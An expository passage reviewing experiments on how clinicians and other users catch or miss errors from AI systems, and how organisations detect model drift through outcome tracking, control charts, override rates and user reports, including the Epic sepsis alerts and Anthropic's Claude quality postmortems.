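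Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, used a real AI system and its actual mistakes. The system had done well on its developers' test images but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from a hospital. Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each judged three randomly chosen examinations. They first decided without AI help whether an image showed an abnormality. Then they saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas that counted most in the AI's answer, and finally the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage.

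| Share of correct answers | Alone | After heatmap | After AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Students, AI correct | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Radiographers, AI correct | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |

After seeing the diagnosis, the students had a hit rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 43%, which gives a d′ of only 0.2. For the radiographers, the rates were 64% and 35%, and d′ was about 0.8. But the difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant. The first and last judgements are also not strictly comparable, because participants judged single images at first and whole examinations at the end. The groups differed more clearly in how often they said the AI's diagnosis had changed their decision, which was 33% of cases for students and 19% for radiographers.

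Wrong advice did much less damage here than in the mammography experiment. The participants had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and the AI was so poor that their trust in it fell during the session. A yes-or-no question is also easier to guess correctly than a BI-RADS category. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered.

### Scores and diagrams from generative AI

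Obvious errors are easier to catch, and *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured by how much. The system it describes uses three language-model agents to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on points such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some AI scores with false ones at least two points away from the original, and they analysed 26 of these planted errors. In the instructions, they told participants that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention the false scores.

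Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if the participant rated their agreement with the AI's score as 1 or 2 out of 5. Participants caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores, so d′ was about 1.1. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, where the AI gave the best possible mark to a video that deserved the worst, or the reverse.

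The researchers also report an AUC of 0.77, which is the chance that a randomly chosen planted error gets a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score. Guessing would give 0.5. Because the AUC uses the whole agreement scale rather than a single cutoff between accepting and rejecting, it can be 0.77 when the hit rate is 44%.

Participants changed their own scores in only 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. This is less worrying than it sounds, because participants already had their own scores, and someone who rejects a false AI score has no reason to change theirs. The 17% rate for correct AI scores is harder to judge, because an AI score could count as correct when it was one point off.

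Some errors required knowledge the participants lacked. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 participants accepted this when they watched alone, and one said they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI flagged the error. Dong and colleagues had left out planted errors that required outside knowledge to catch, so 44% may be too high for a mix that includes such errors.

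People use a system less once they see it make errors, though perhaps not in the cases where using it less matters. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded.

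The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Under the payment rule, the best bid is the chance of success times 50 cents, so participants who expected to succeed as often as the tool did in the demonstration should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. They may have bid less because they had to write their own instructions, but their bids also fell by only 6 cents between one failure and five, instead of 20. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues measured reliance and told participants the results, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would have spotted the failures themselves.

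### Physicians and wrong language-model advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a randomised trial of what physicians do with wrong advice from a chatbot. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described the plan for the trial in *Trust or Verify?*. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in how language models work and fail, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

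Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If those averages cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three where neither received flawed advice, the loss on each of the other three was about 28 points. Flawed advice also lowered the share of correct first-choice diagnoses from 90.5% to 76.1%. This harm occurred even though the physicians could choose whether to look at the advice.

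*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which the errors were GPT-4's own. 101 radiologists in the United States were given 20 published cases with images. One group worked alone, and the others saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong in 20% to 35% of cases, depending on the format and, for the list, counting only the first item.

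When the model's single diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases and a different one in about 70%. This is far higher than the detection rate in the mammography experiment, but it is an imperfect measure of detection. A radiologist who made the same mistake independently counts as having followed the model, and one who gave a different answer may never have considered whether the model was wrong.

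Someone can also judge a case correctly and still act on the AI's mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong risk estimates from a language model while they gave breast images a BI-RADS category and separately chose how to manage the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate. A study that recorded only the category would have counted these cases as resistance to the AI. In 4.3% of evaluations, trainees chose the wrong category but the right management.

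### Why people miss errors

The clearest evidence of automation bias comes from a task that people can do well alone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in each of 60 pictures. A simulated AI gave a recommendation with each picture. It was wrong on all ten pictures with one mix of colours and correct on the rest, much like a model with a correlation error. In their third experiment, with 243 people, those who had no AI advice misjudged these ten pictures 4% of the time, while those who had advice and no warning misjudged them 35% of the time.

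The correct answer was on the screen in both conditions, so lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Blind faith in the AI can't fully explain it either, because more than 80% of the participants with advice said afterwards that they had noticed errors, and they put the AI's error rate at about 20%, when it was 17%. People can know roughly how often a system is wrong and still follow it when it is wrong.

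People may miss errors that an AI doesn't flag because of where they look. In the eye-tracking experiment, readers' gaze changed only when the AI's prompts were incorrect. Sánchez suggests that readers may treat the absence of a prompt as information. The experiment supports this, but ten readers are too few to settle it.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A person who reads "malignant" before looking at an image may search it for signs of cancer. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert, and the advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what looks like excessive trust in machines is probably a general effect of advice. The experiment did not separate anchoring from deference, in which physicians notice that the advice conflicts with their own judgement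 but assume the adviser knows better.

The effort of checking also seems to matter. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to confirm independently. This fits Sánchez's hypothesis that a doctor can quickly inspect advice given as a mark on a scan, but that checking a diagnosis given in prose takes about as much thought as making one.

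The remaining explanations are plausible but have weaker support. If errors are rare, most of an operator's suspicions turn out to be wrong, and she may raise her threshold. In the table of thresholds above, going from "some" to "a lot" gives her 76 fewer false alarms but halves the errors she catches. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* suggests that radiologists' thresholds may similarly shift when their reading list contains more cancers than usual. That concerns the rate of disease, though, and none of the experiments described here varied the rate of AI errors to test whether people miss a larger share of them when they are rare.

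Workload is also a common explanation for why people miss wrong outputs. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, and Qazi and colleagues assume in their protocol that cognitive demands contribute to automation bias. But everyone in their trial had the same cases and 75 minutes to work on them, so the trial can't show what effect a lighter workload would have had.

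Fluent wording may make a wrong answer sound more certain than it is. Sánchez calls this concern plausible and untested. The trials with chatbots compared wrong content with correct content but did not vary the fluency. A good test would give people the same wrong diagnosis in polished and in clumsy prose.

### Warnings

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in all three experiments. In the first, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest were told nothing about accuracy. The other two experiments recruited participants online, and some of them read that AI systems are not infallible and can make biased and wrong recommendations. The hit rates below are for the pictures on which the AI was always wrong, and the false-alarm rates are for pictures of about the same difficulty on which it was correct. The d′ values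 are rough calculations from the group averages.

| Experiment | What participants read | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 87% | 7% | 2.6 |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 80% | 6% | 2.4 |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 71% | 5% | 2.2 |
| 2 | General warning | 83% | 6% | 2.5 |
| 2 | No warning | 70% | 6% | 2.1 |
| 3 | General warning | 68% | 5% | 2.1 |
| 3 | No warning | 65% | 3% | 2.3 |

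In the first two experiments, warnings led people to reject more of the wrong outputs (the hit rate) but hardly changed how often they rejected correct ones (the false-alarm rate). The wording of the warning mattered less than the first three rows suggest. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant, and the "20% wrong" warning was clearly better than no information only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures.

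In the third experiment, the same general warning as in the second had no clear benefit while the AI was on. After the AI was switched off, warned participants copied its mistake in 15% of cases, compared with 24% for unwarned participants. A warning is easy to add and may help, but this evidence doesn't show that it works reliably.

Warnings have been less effective in other experiments. In work that Vicente and Matute cite, Vered and colleagues told participants about an AI's limitations and possible sources of error, but the participants still followed its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even though they knew the system was unreliable. A warning about a system's average reliability doesn't show whether a particular output is wrong. The cell pictures were also unusually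 easy to judge, so participants who became suspicious could see the right answer at once.

Some warnings probably make people reject more AI outputs, both right and wrong ones. Kim and Song, also cited by Vicente and Matute, found that people accepted less AI advice after reading about its accuracy, whether as a success rate or an error rate. Without separate figures for good and bad advice, this could mean only that people rejected more good advice. When Gaba and colleagues gave people a fair model along with a warning about bias, people trusted the model less. Five radiology societies call this kind of unwarranted rejection algorithmic aversion in their 2024 joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

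### Deciding before seeing the advice

An operator who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Participants in the radiography and teaching-video experiments did this, and both groups followed wrong advice less readily than the radiologists in the mammography experiment. But neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so they can't show that answering first made the difference. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that interfaces which force people to think can reduce overreliance.

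People who decide before seeing an AI's output may anchor on their own answer. In a trial reviewed by Sánchez, 50 physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One of the researchers' untested explanations was that physicians held on to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. If so, deciding first would make people more likely to reject both wrong outputs and correct ones. It is still a sensible rule where accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a correct one, provided that the operator can do the task unaided.

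### Explanations and confidence displays

Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists were most accurate overall when they saw the model's step-by-step reasoning. These radiologists were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. The researchers conclude that explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

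Their figures on wrong diagnoses don't support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases when it came with step-by-step reasoning, about as often as without it, so the gain must have come from elsewhere. The model was right more often in this format (80% of cases, compared with 75%), but the advantage over the single diagnosis remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Perhaps the reasoning persuaded radiologists to accept correct diagnoses they would otherwise have rejected. That would lower F and leave H unchanged, which is useful but doesn't protect against errors.

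Radiologists did worse with a list of alternative diagnoses, giving its wrong first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, although doctors use such lists to keep an open mind. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had received a biased answer did no better after they also saw the model's reasoning. In the radiography experiment, students became less accurate after seeing heatmaps, whether the AI was right or wrong. Explanations may help so little partly because many don't show how a model reached its answer. Sánchez points out that software often computes them afterwards as approximations, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

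A confidence display can help people catch more wrong outputs only if the system's confidence is lower when it is wrong. The AI in the radiography experiment reported 99.3% confidence in one wrong diagnosis and 83.6% in a correct one. A radiographer who relied on those percentages would have doubted the correct diagnosis more than the wrong one.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with the help of ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a confidence rating and a traffic light that averaged the judgements of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

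That is the most encouraging result for any display described here, but a single score can't show whether the physicians rejected more of the wrong advice or made better use of the correct advice. They also saw both cues together, so either could have been responsible. The errors were planted, and three other models may well detect a mistake that a researcher inserted but give the same answer as ChatGPT when it makes a mistake that language models tend to share.

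### Training on known errors

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all been trained to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong advice still misled them. As Sánchez notes, this doesn't show that the training was useless, because the trial had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have done worse.

Training on specific errors seems more promising than a general course. An operator at the waterworks who has seen how the new bearings cause false alerts knows which alerts to doubt and what to check. This should help her catch more of the false alerts without making her doubt the others. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which descriptions of an AI's weak points helped people find its errors, supports this.

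Just letting people see failures is less precise. Vicente and Matute cite experiments in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed it less afterwards, and others in which a bad first impression made people too reluctant to use the AI. People who saw more failures in the diagram experiment also bid less. A trainer should therefore mix wrong outputs with correct ones and score both wrong outputs accepted and correct outputs rejected, so that a trainee can't pass by rejecting everything.

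### From the laboratory to daily work

Experimenters include many more errors than most working systems produce, so that they have enough to analyze. The AI was wrong in 17% of the cell pictures, 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, 43% of the X-ray examinations and half of the written cases given to the physicians with flawed advice. With fewer errors, as in most working systems, the results would look different even if hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same. The next table shows results for the operator with H = 0.6 and F = 0.1 when only the number of errors changes.

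| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Correct outputs rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 200 | 50 | 86% |
| 300 | 180 | 120 | 70 | 72% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 95 | 24% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 99 | 6% |

If half of the outputs in a laboratory study are wrong, a reviewer who suspects an error is usually right. If only 1% of outputs are wrong at work, 94% of the same reviewer's suspicions are false alarms. She would have good reason to become less suspicious, and would then catch a smaller share of the wrong outputs at work than she did in the laboratory.

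High error rates also occur outside laboratories. After the bearings at the waterworks were changed, ten of the twelve alerts each month were false. But the staff had by then seen years of mostly correct alerts, whereas participants in an experiment see a steady mixture of right and wrong outputs within an hour. These experiments do not show how quickly people notice that a good system has become a bad one.

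Studies that simulate an AI system also differ from real use. The mammography experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice, and the first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust it. Researchers also choose which errors to plant. Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, as with the teaching videos, but a deliberately misleading diagnosis could also be more harmful than a typical mistake.

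Studies could underestimate or overestimate how often doctors catch wrong outputs in practice. Participants may check less than they would at work, because carelessness harms no patient and nobody will hold them responsible, or more, because they know someone is studying them. Doctors at work can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, but they also have interruptions and a queue. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models have used static written cases or structured tasks instead of real-time consultations.

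The percentages don't carry over directly, but the direction of some effects probably does, since wrong advice made both students and specialists less accurate, whether the systems were real or simulated and whether the errors were natural or planted.

AI support can still produce good results in practice. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and were equally good at clearing healthy women. The trial compared whole screening programmes and did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

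An AI can raise average accuracy even if people are bad at catching its errors. Suppose it is wrong in 5% of cases, and a clinician's accuracy in those cases falls by 40 percentage points. In the other 95%, correct advice raises her accuracy by 5 points. Overall, she loses 0.05 × 40 = 2 points and gains 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, so her average accuracy rises by 2.75 points. But the patients in the 5% do much worse, and if they share a feature that the model handles badly, patients with that feature will keep getting worse results.

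## How organisations find errors that individual users miss

If a model keeps failing one kind of patient, each clinician may see only one or two of the failures, and a single failure looks like bad luck. A correlation error produces many wrong outputs with something in common, so people can detect it by comparing them.

At the waterworks, one in three alerts used to be false, and now ten of the twelve each month are. Each of the three shifts handles only four of them. At the old rate, a shift would have three or more false alerts in about 11% of months, so one bad month gives it little reason to worry. The whole plant would have ten or more about once in 1,800 months. Anyone who adds up the three shift logs therefore has strong evidence that something has changed, provided the mechanics wrote down what they found when they opened each pump.

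The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It ran in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez cites an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, in which about 88% of the model's alerts were false and the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Staff could have noticed many of the false alerts, but the missed episodes were harder to connect with the model because they produced no alert and were spread across many wards and months.

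### Comparing predictions with outcomes

An organisation can store each prediction, wait for the outcome and count how often the two agree. This requires a reliable record of outcomes, and the results come late. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Outcomes arrived one to three days after the prediction for a patient deterioration model, three to fourteen days for a sepsis model, and two to eight weeks for a diagnostic tool. The organisation then needed enough outcomes to tell a real decline in performance from chance.

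Kopanitsa measured two properties of each system. One was the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the event than to one who doesn't. The other was calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the event. Statisticians often check this by fitting a line:

log-odds of actual risk = a + b × log-odds of predicted risk.

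In a perfectly calibrated model, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

| System | AUROC before use | Months 1–6 | Later | Slope before use | Months 1–6 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
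| Imaging risk | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during this time. In the first six months, the AUROC of the deterioration and sepsis models barely changed, but their calibration slope clearly fell. The deterioration model's slope eventually reached 0.71, with an intercept of −0.36. If both values come from the same fitted line, a predicted risk of 80% then meant an actual risk of about 65%. The model still ranked patients fairly well, but staff who intervened whenever the predicted risk passed a fixed level would have intervened for too many patients.

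Kopanitsa concludes that calibration usually fails before discrimination. The imaging model was an exception: its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while the change in its calibration slope was within the margin of error. The study has a single author and covers four anonymous systems in one organisation, so the order may differ at other hospitals. Tracking both measures takes little extra work once the outcomes are available.

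Comparing predictions with outcomes can miss an error if the organisation measures the wrong outcome. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for additional care. It used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. Comparing its scores with later spending might not have revealed the error. The auditors found it by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were, using data from 49,618 people.

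A good average result can also hide errors in particular subgroups. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, one participant described a model that performed very well on one group and failed on other subgroups. An organisation can calculate results for each group separately, but collecting enough outcomes takes longer for small groups. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists obtaining enough outcome data and identifying affected subgroups as open problems.

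### Outcomes that change because someone acted

Acting on a correct prediction can make it look wrong. Suppose a hospital's model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of returning within 30 days. Nurses telephone all of them after discharge, and the calls prevent a quarter of the returns. Only 30 patients come back, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk by ten percentage points. If engineers retrain it on these results, it will predict a lower risk for similar patients, and some of them may no longer get the calls.

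The same effect can hide drift. Suppose the true risk without calls rises to 53% but the model still predicts 40%. If the calls still prevent a quarter of the returns, about 40% of patients come back and the prediction looks accurate.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) uses readmission as its main example of this problem and warns that standard monitoring methods largely assume that a model doesn't influence its surroundings. Comparing the hospital before and after installation doesn't solve the problem because, as *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* points out, it cannot separate the model's effect from trends already under way. The same paper also describes a feedback loop in which staff actions become inputs. For example, if a model counts how often nurses check a patient's vital signs, a worried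 nurse raises the patient's score by checking more often.

A hospital could hide the prediction from staff for some randomly chosen patients, then compare outcomes. This gives the clearest answer, but it may be unacceptable if people think the model saves lives. Checking is sometimes easier. At the waterworks, a mechanic can record the state of a bearing before replacing it, so the plant can find out whether the alert was right without letting a pump fail.

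### Input data and control charts

Monitoring the inputs gives earlier warning because it doesn't require waiting for outcomes. An organisation needs a record of normal data so that it can spot missing fields, late measurements or unusual values. In Kopanitsa's four systems, missing data increased before calibration declined or at about the same time. In the deterioration and sepsis models, the additional missing data was mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Missing inputs were much more strongly associated with poor calibration (standardised coefficients of −0.42 and −0.38) than changes in patient demographics were (−0.05 and −0.04). These are associations, so repairing the data feed might not restore calibration.

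For images, engineers can compare numerical summaries of new scans with those of older ones. They can also look for changes in scanner settings or in the model's predictions. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CheXstray, a system that combines all three into a single measure of drift for chest X-rays.

Organisations know about some changes before they affect any data. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) recommends that hospitals watch for new scanners, new laboratory tests, new diagnostic codes and updates to the records software. A routine update can change the definition of a variable, so that the model receives the wrong quantity without any sign of a fault. A purchasing clerk at the waterworks could have told the model's operators about the new bearings on the day the plant ordered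 them.

Monitoring a model's inputs can't show whether its predictions are wrong. A change in the inputs may be harmless, as when a hospital admits more patients of a kind the model handles well. Inputs can also look normal after their meaning has changed.

A control chart graphs a measure over time, with limits based on a period when the process worked well, to help people decide whether a change is larger than ordinary variation. Suppose the waterworks normally has three alerts a month, and the count rises as mechanics gradually fit the new bearings. If alerts occur independently, the standard deviation of the monthly count is √3, or about 1.7, and the common limit of three standard deviations above the mean is about 8.2 alerts.

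A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, reacts to small changes that persist. In this example, an engineer subtracts 4 from each month's count and adds the result to a running total, which never falls below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − 4).

Here x_t is the number of alerts in month t. A total above 6 triggers an investigation.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
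| Alerts | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The CUSUM gives a warning in month 6, one month before the simple chart. A lower limit would give an earlier warning but also more false ones. False warnings also increase with the number of charts. A hospital that tests 20 stable measures a week, each with a 5% chance of a false warning, will average one a week.

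Control charts only detect change, so a model that performed badly from the start can produce a steady chart. They also don't identify the cause of a change. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system in which crossing a limit triggers a new test of the model in silent mode, where it runs on real cases but clinicians don't see its outputs. If the problem remains, the hospital returns to an earlier version of the model.

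### Sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

In April 2020, three to four weeks after the University of Michigan's hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses there reported that the Epic Sepsis Model was producing too many alerts. The hospital's committee for clinical AI switched the alerts off.

Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired that committee, attribute the decision to false alerts caused by the change in patients. They explain that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The thermometers still worked and the software had not changed, but a fever that had once suggested a bacterial infection could now come from the coronavirus.

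In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the nurses' impression matched the number of alerts. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it, across four systems including Michigan's.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
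| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The nurses were right about the alerts, and Michigan made its decision while alerts were increasing there.

But the counts don't show that more of the alerts were false. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the same 953 patients had triggered alerts and only healthier ones had stayed away, the share would still have risen to 14%. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy and say only that drift could have caused the increase. The claim that the alerts were false comes from Finlayson and colleagues.

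The hospital had reasons to stop the alerts even without measuring their accuracy. Wong and colleagues note that correct alerts can also disrupt care when staff are short, and that many hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis. Waiting for confirmed diagnoses would have delayed the decision. The nurses' reports were an early sign of a problem, the alert counts could partly confirm them, and the committee had the authority to act.

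### Override rates

Organisations can also count how often operators reject outputs. This count is available immediately, but the software needs to record each override, preferably with a reason. Gaube and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of overrides, which might show that a model fails in one department or after a software update.

A single override rate is hard to interpret. For example, the operator from the previous section rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. The next table shows two ways her overrides could fall from 125 to 105 per 1,000 outputs.

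| Per 1,000 outputs | Before | Better outputs | Less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 30 | 6 | 25 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 95 | 99 | 80 |
| Override rate | 12.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 4 | 25 |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell whether the model has improved or the operator has become less careful. The number of accepted errors differs, at 4 and 25, but someone has to check the outputs the operator accepted to find them. Gaube and colleagues also list another signal, the time people take to process an output. If that time falls along with the override rate, it is more likely that the operator is checking less, although an experienced operator may simply have become faster.

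A rising override rate is also ambiguous, since operators may override correct outputs that are inconvenient. In the two systems where Kopanitsa had data on how staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, these data were only weakly associated with declining calibration, and the association could have been due to chance. Missing inputs were a far better indicator of declining calibration. The override rate also won't reveal any error that operators consistently accept, including most correlation errors that look plausible.

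### User reports

Reports from users can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, analysed 107 comments on Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to medical appointments and enters information in the patient's record. One clinician reported that the agent had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. Eight comments were about confusion between speakers. The developers traced this confusion to vague instructions in a prompt, rewrote them and switched to speech recognition software that was better at telling voices apart. Such reports then became much rarer.

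Over three months, the share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes Hyperscribe, see this as evidence that their process works. They may be right, but these are shares of comments, not error rates, and they would also improve if frustrated users stopped commenting. In the company's controlled tests, versions with revised prompts and output formats scored about the same as the original, with medians of 83% to 84%. The median rose to about 95% when the developers adopted newer language models, so fixes made in response to users' comments may explain only part of the improvement.

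Reports can arrive within minutes of an error, but only if users notice it and have an easy way to report it, so errors that look normal produce few reports. Finlayson and colleagues advise hospitals to tell staff what came of their reports, which should encourage them to send more. Organisations also need to know the total number of outputs, because ten complaints about 100 answers is a much higher rate than ten complaints about a million.

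### Degraded answers from Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, relied heavily on user reports when some of Claude's answers became worse in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. Like correlation errors and drift, these faults were hard to detect because most answers were fine.

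Users began to complain in early August, but at first the company could not tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The first fault, which began on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. Two more faults followed in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other, in a compiler that translates programs for the processors, sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options.

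On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the problem affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of the coding agent Claude Code during the period had at least one misrouted message. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing, which made their reports seem contradictory.

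Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and still gives a correct final answer. The evaluations were also noisy, and the company did not run them continuously on the live service. Misrouting was rare enough in early August that, if routing had been random, 100 test requests to the live service would have had a 45% chance of including no misrouted request. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made it harder to find examples of the errors.

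By late August, the complaints were so frequent and persistent that Anthropic began investigating. Specific examples and patterns across different uses helped engineers separate the three faults. They reversed the change behind the stray characters on 2 September and fixed the routing on 4 September, although the routing fix took two more weeks to reach every platform.

The compiler fault was the hardest to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden it until August, when engineers removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. They first saw the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5. They then noticed user reports about Claude Opus 3 that were consistent with it, and reversed the change there too. They also built a small program that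 reproduced the fault but gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests of the live service. In March 2026, users again reported a decline before the company's tests showed one. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three causes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a fault had repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and an instruction to write shorter answers had made the agent's code worse. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's staff had all missed the deletion fault. The instruction had passed weeks of testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one measure.

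Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose product failed, and outsiders can't check most of the details. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, felt misled by the company's earlier responses or doubted that it had fixed everything. Even so, Anthropic had little to gain from falsely admitting that users had twice noticed problems before its own tests did.

### Audits of random samples

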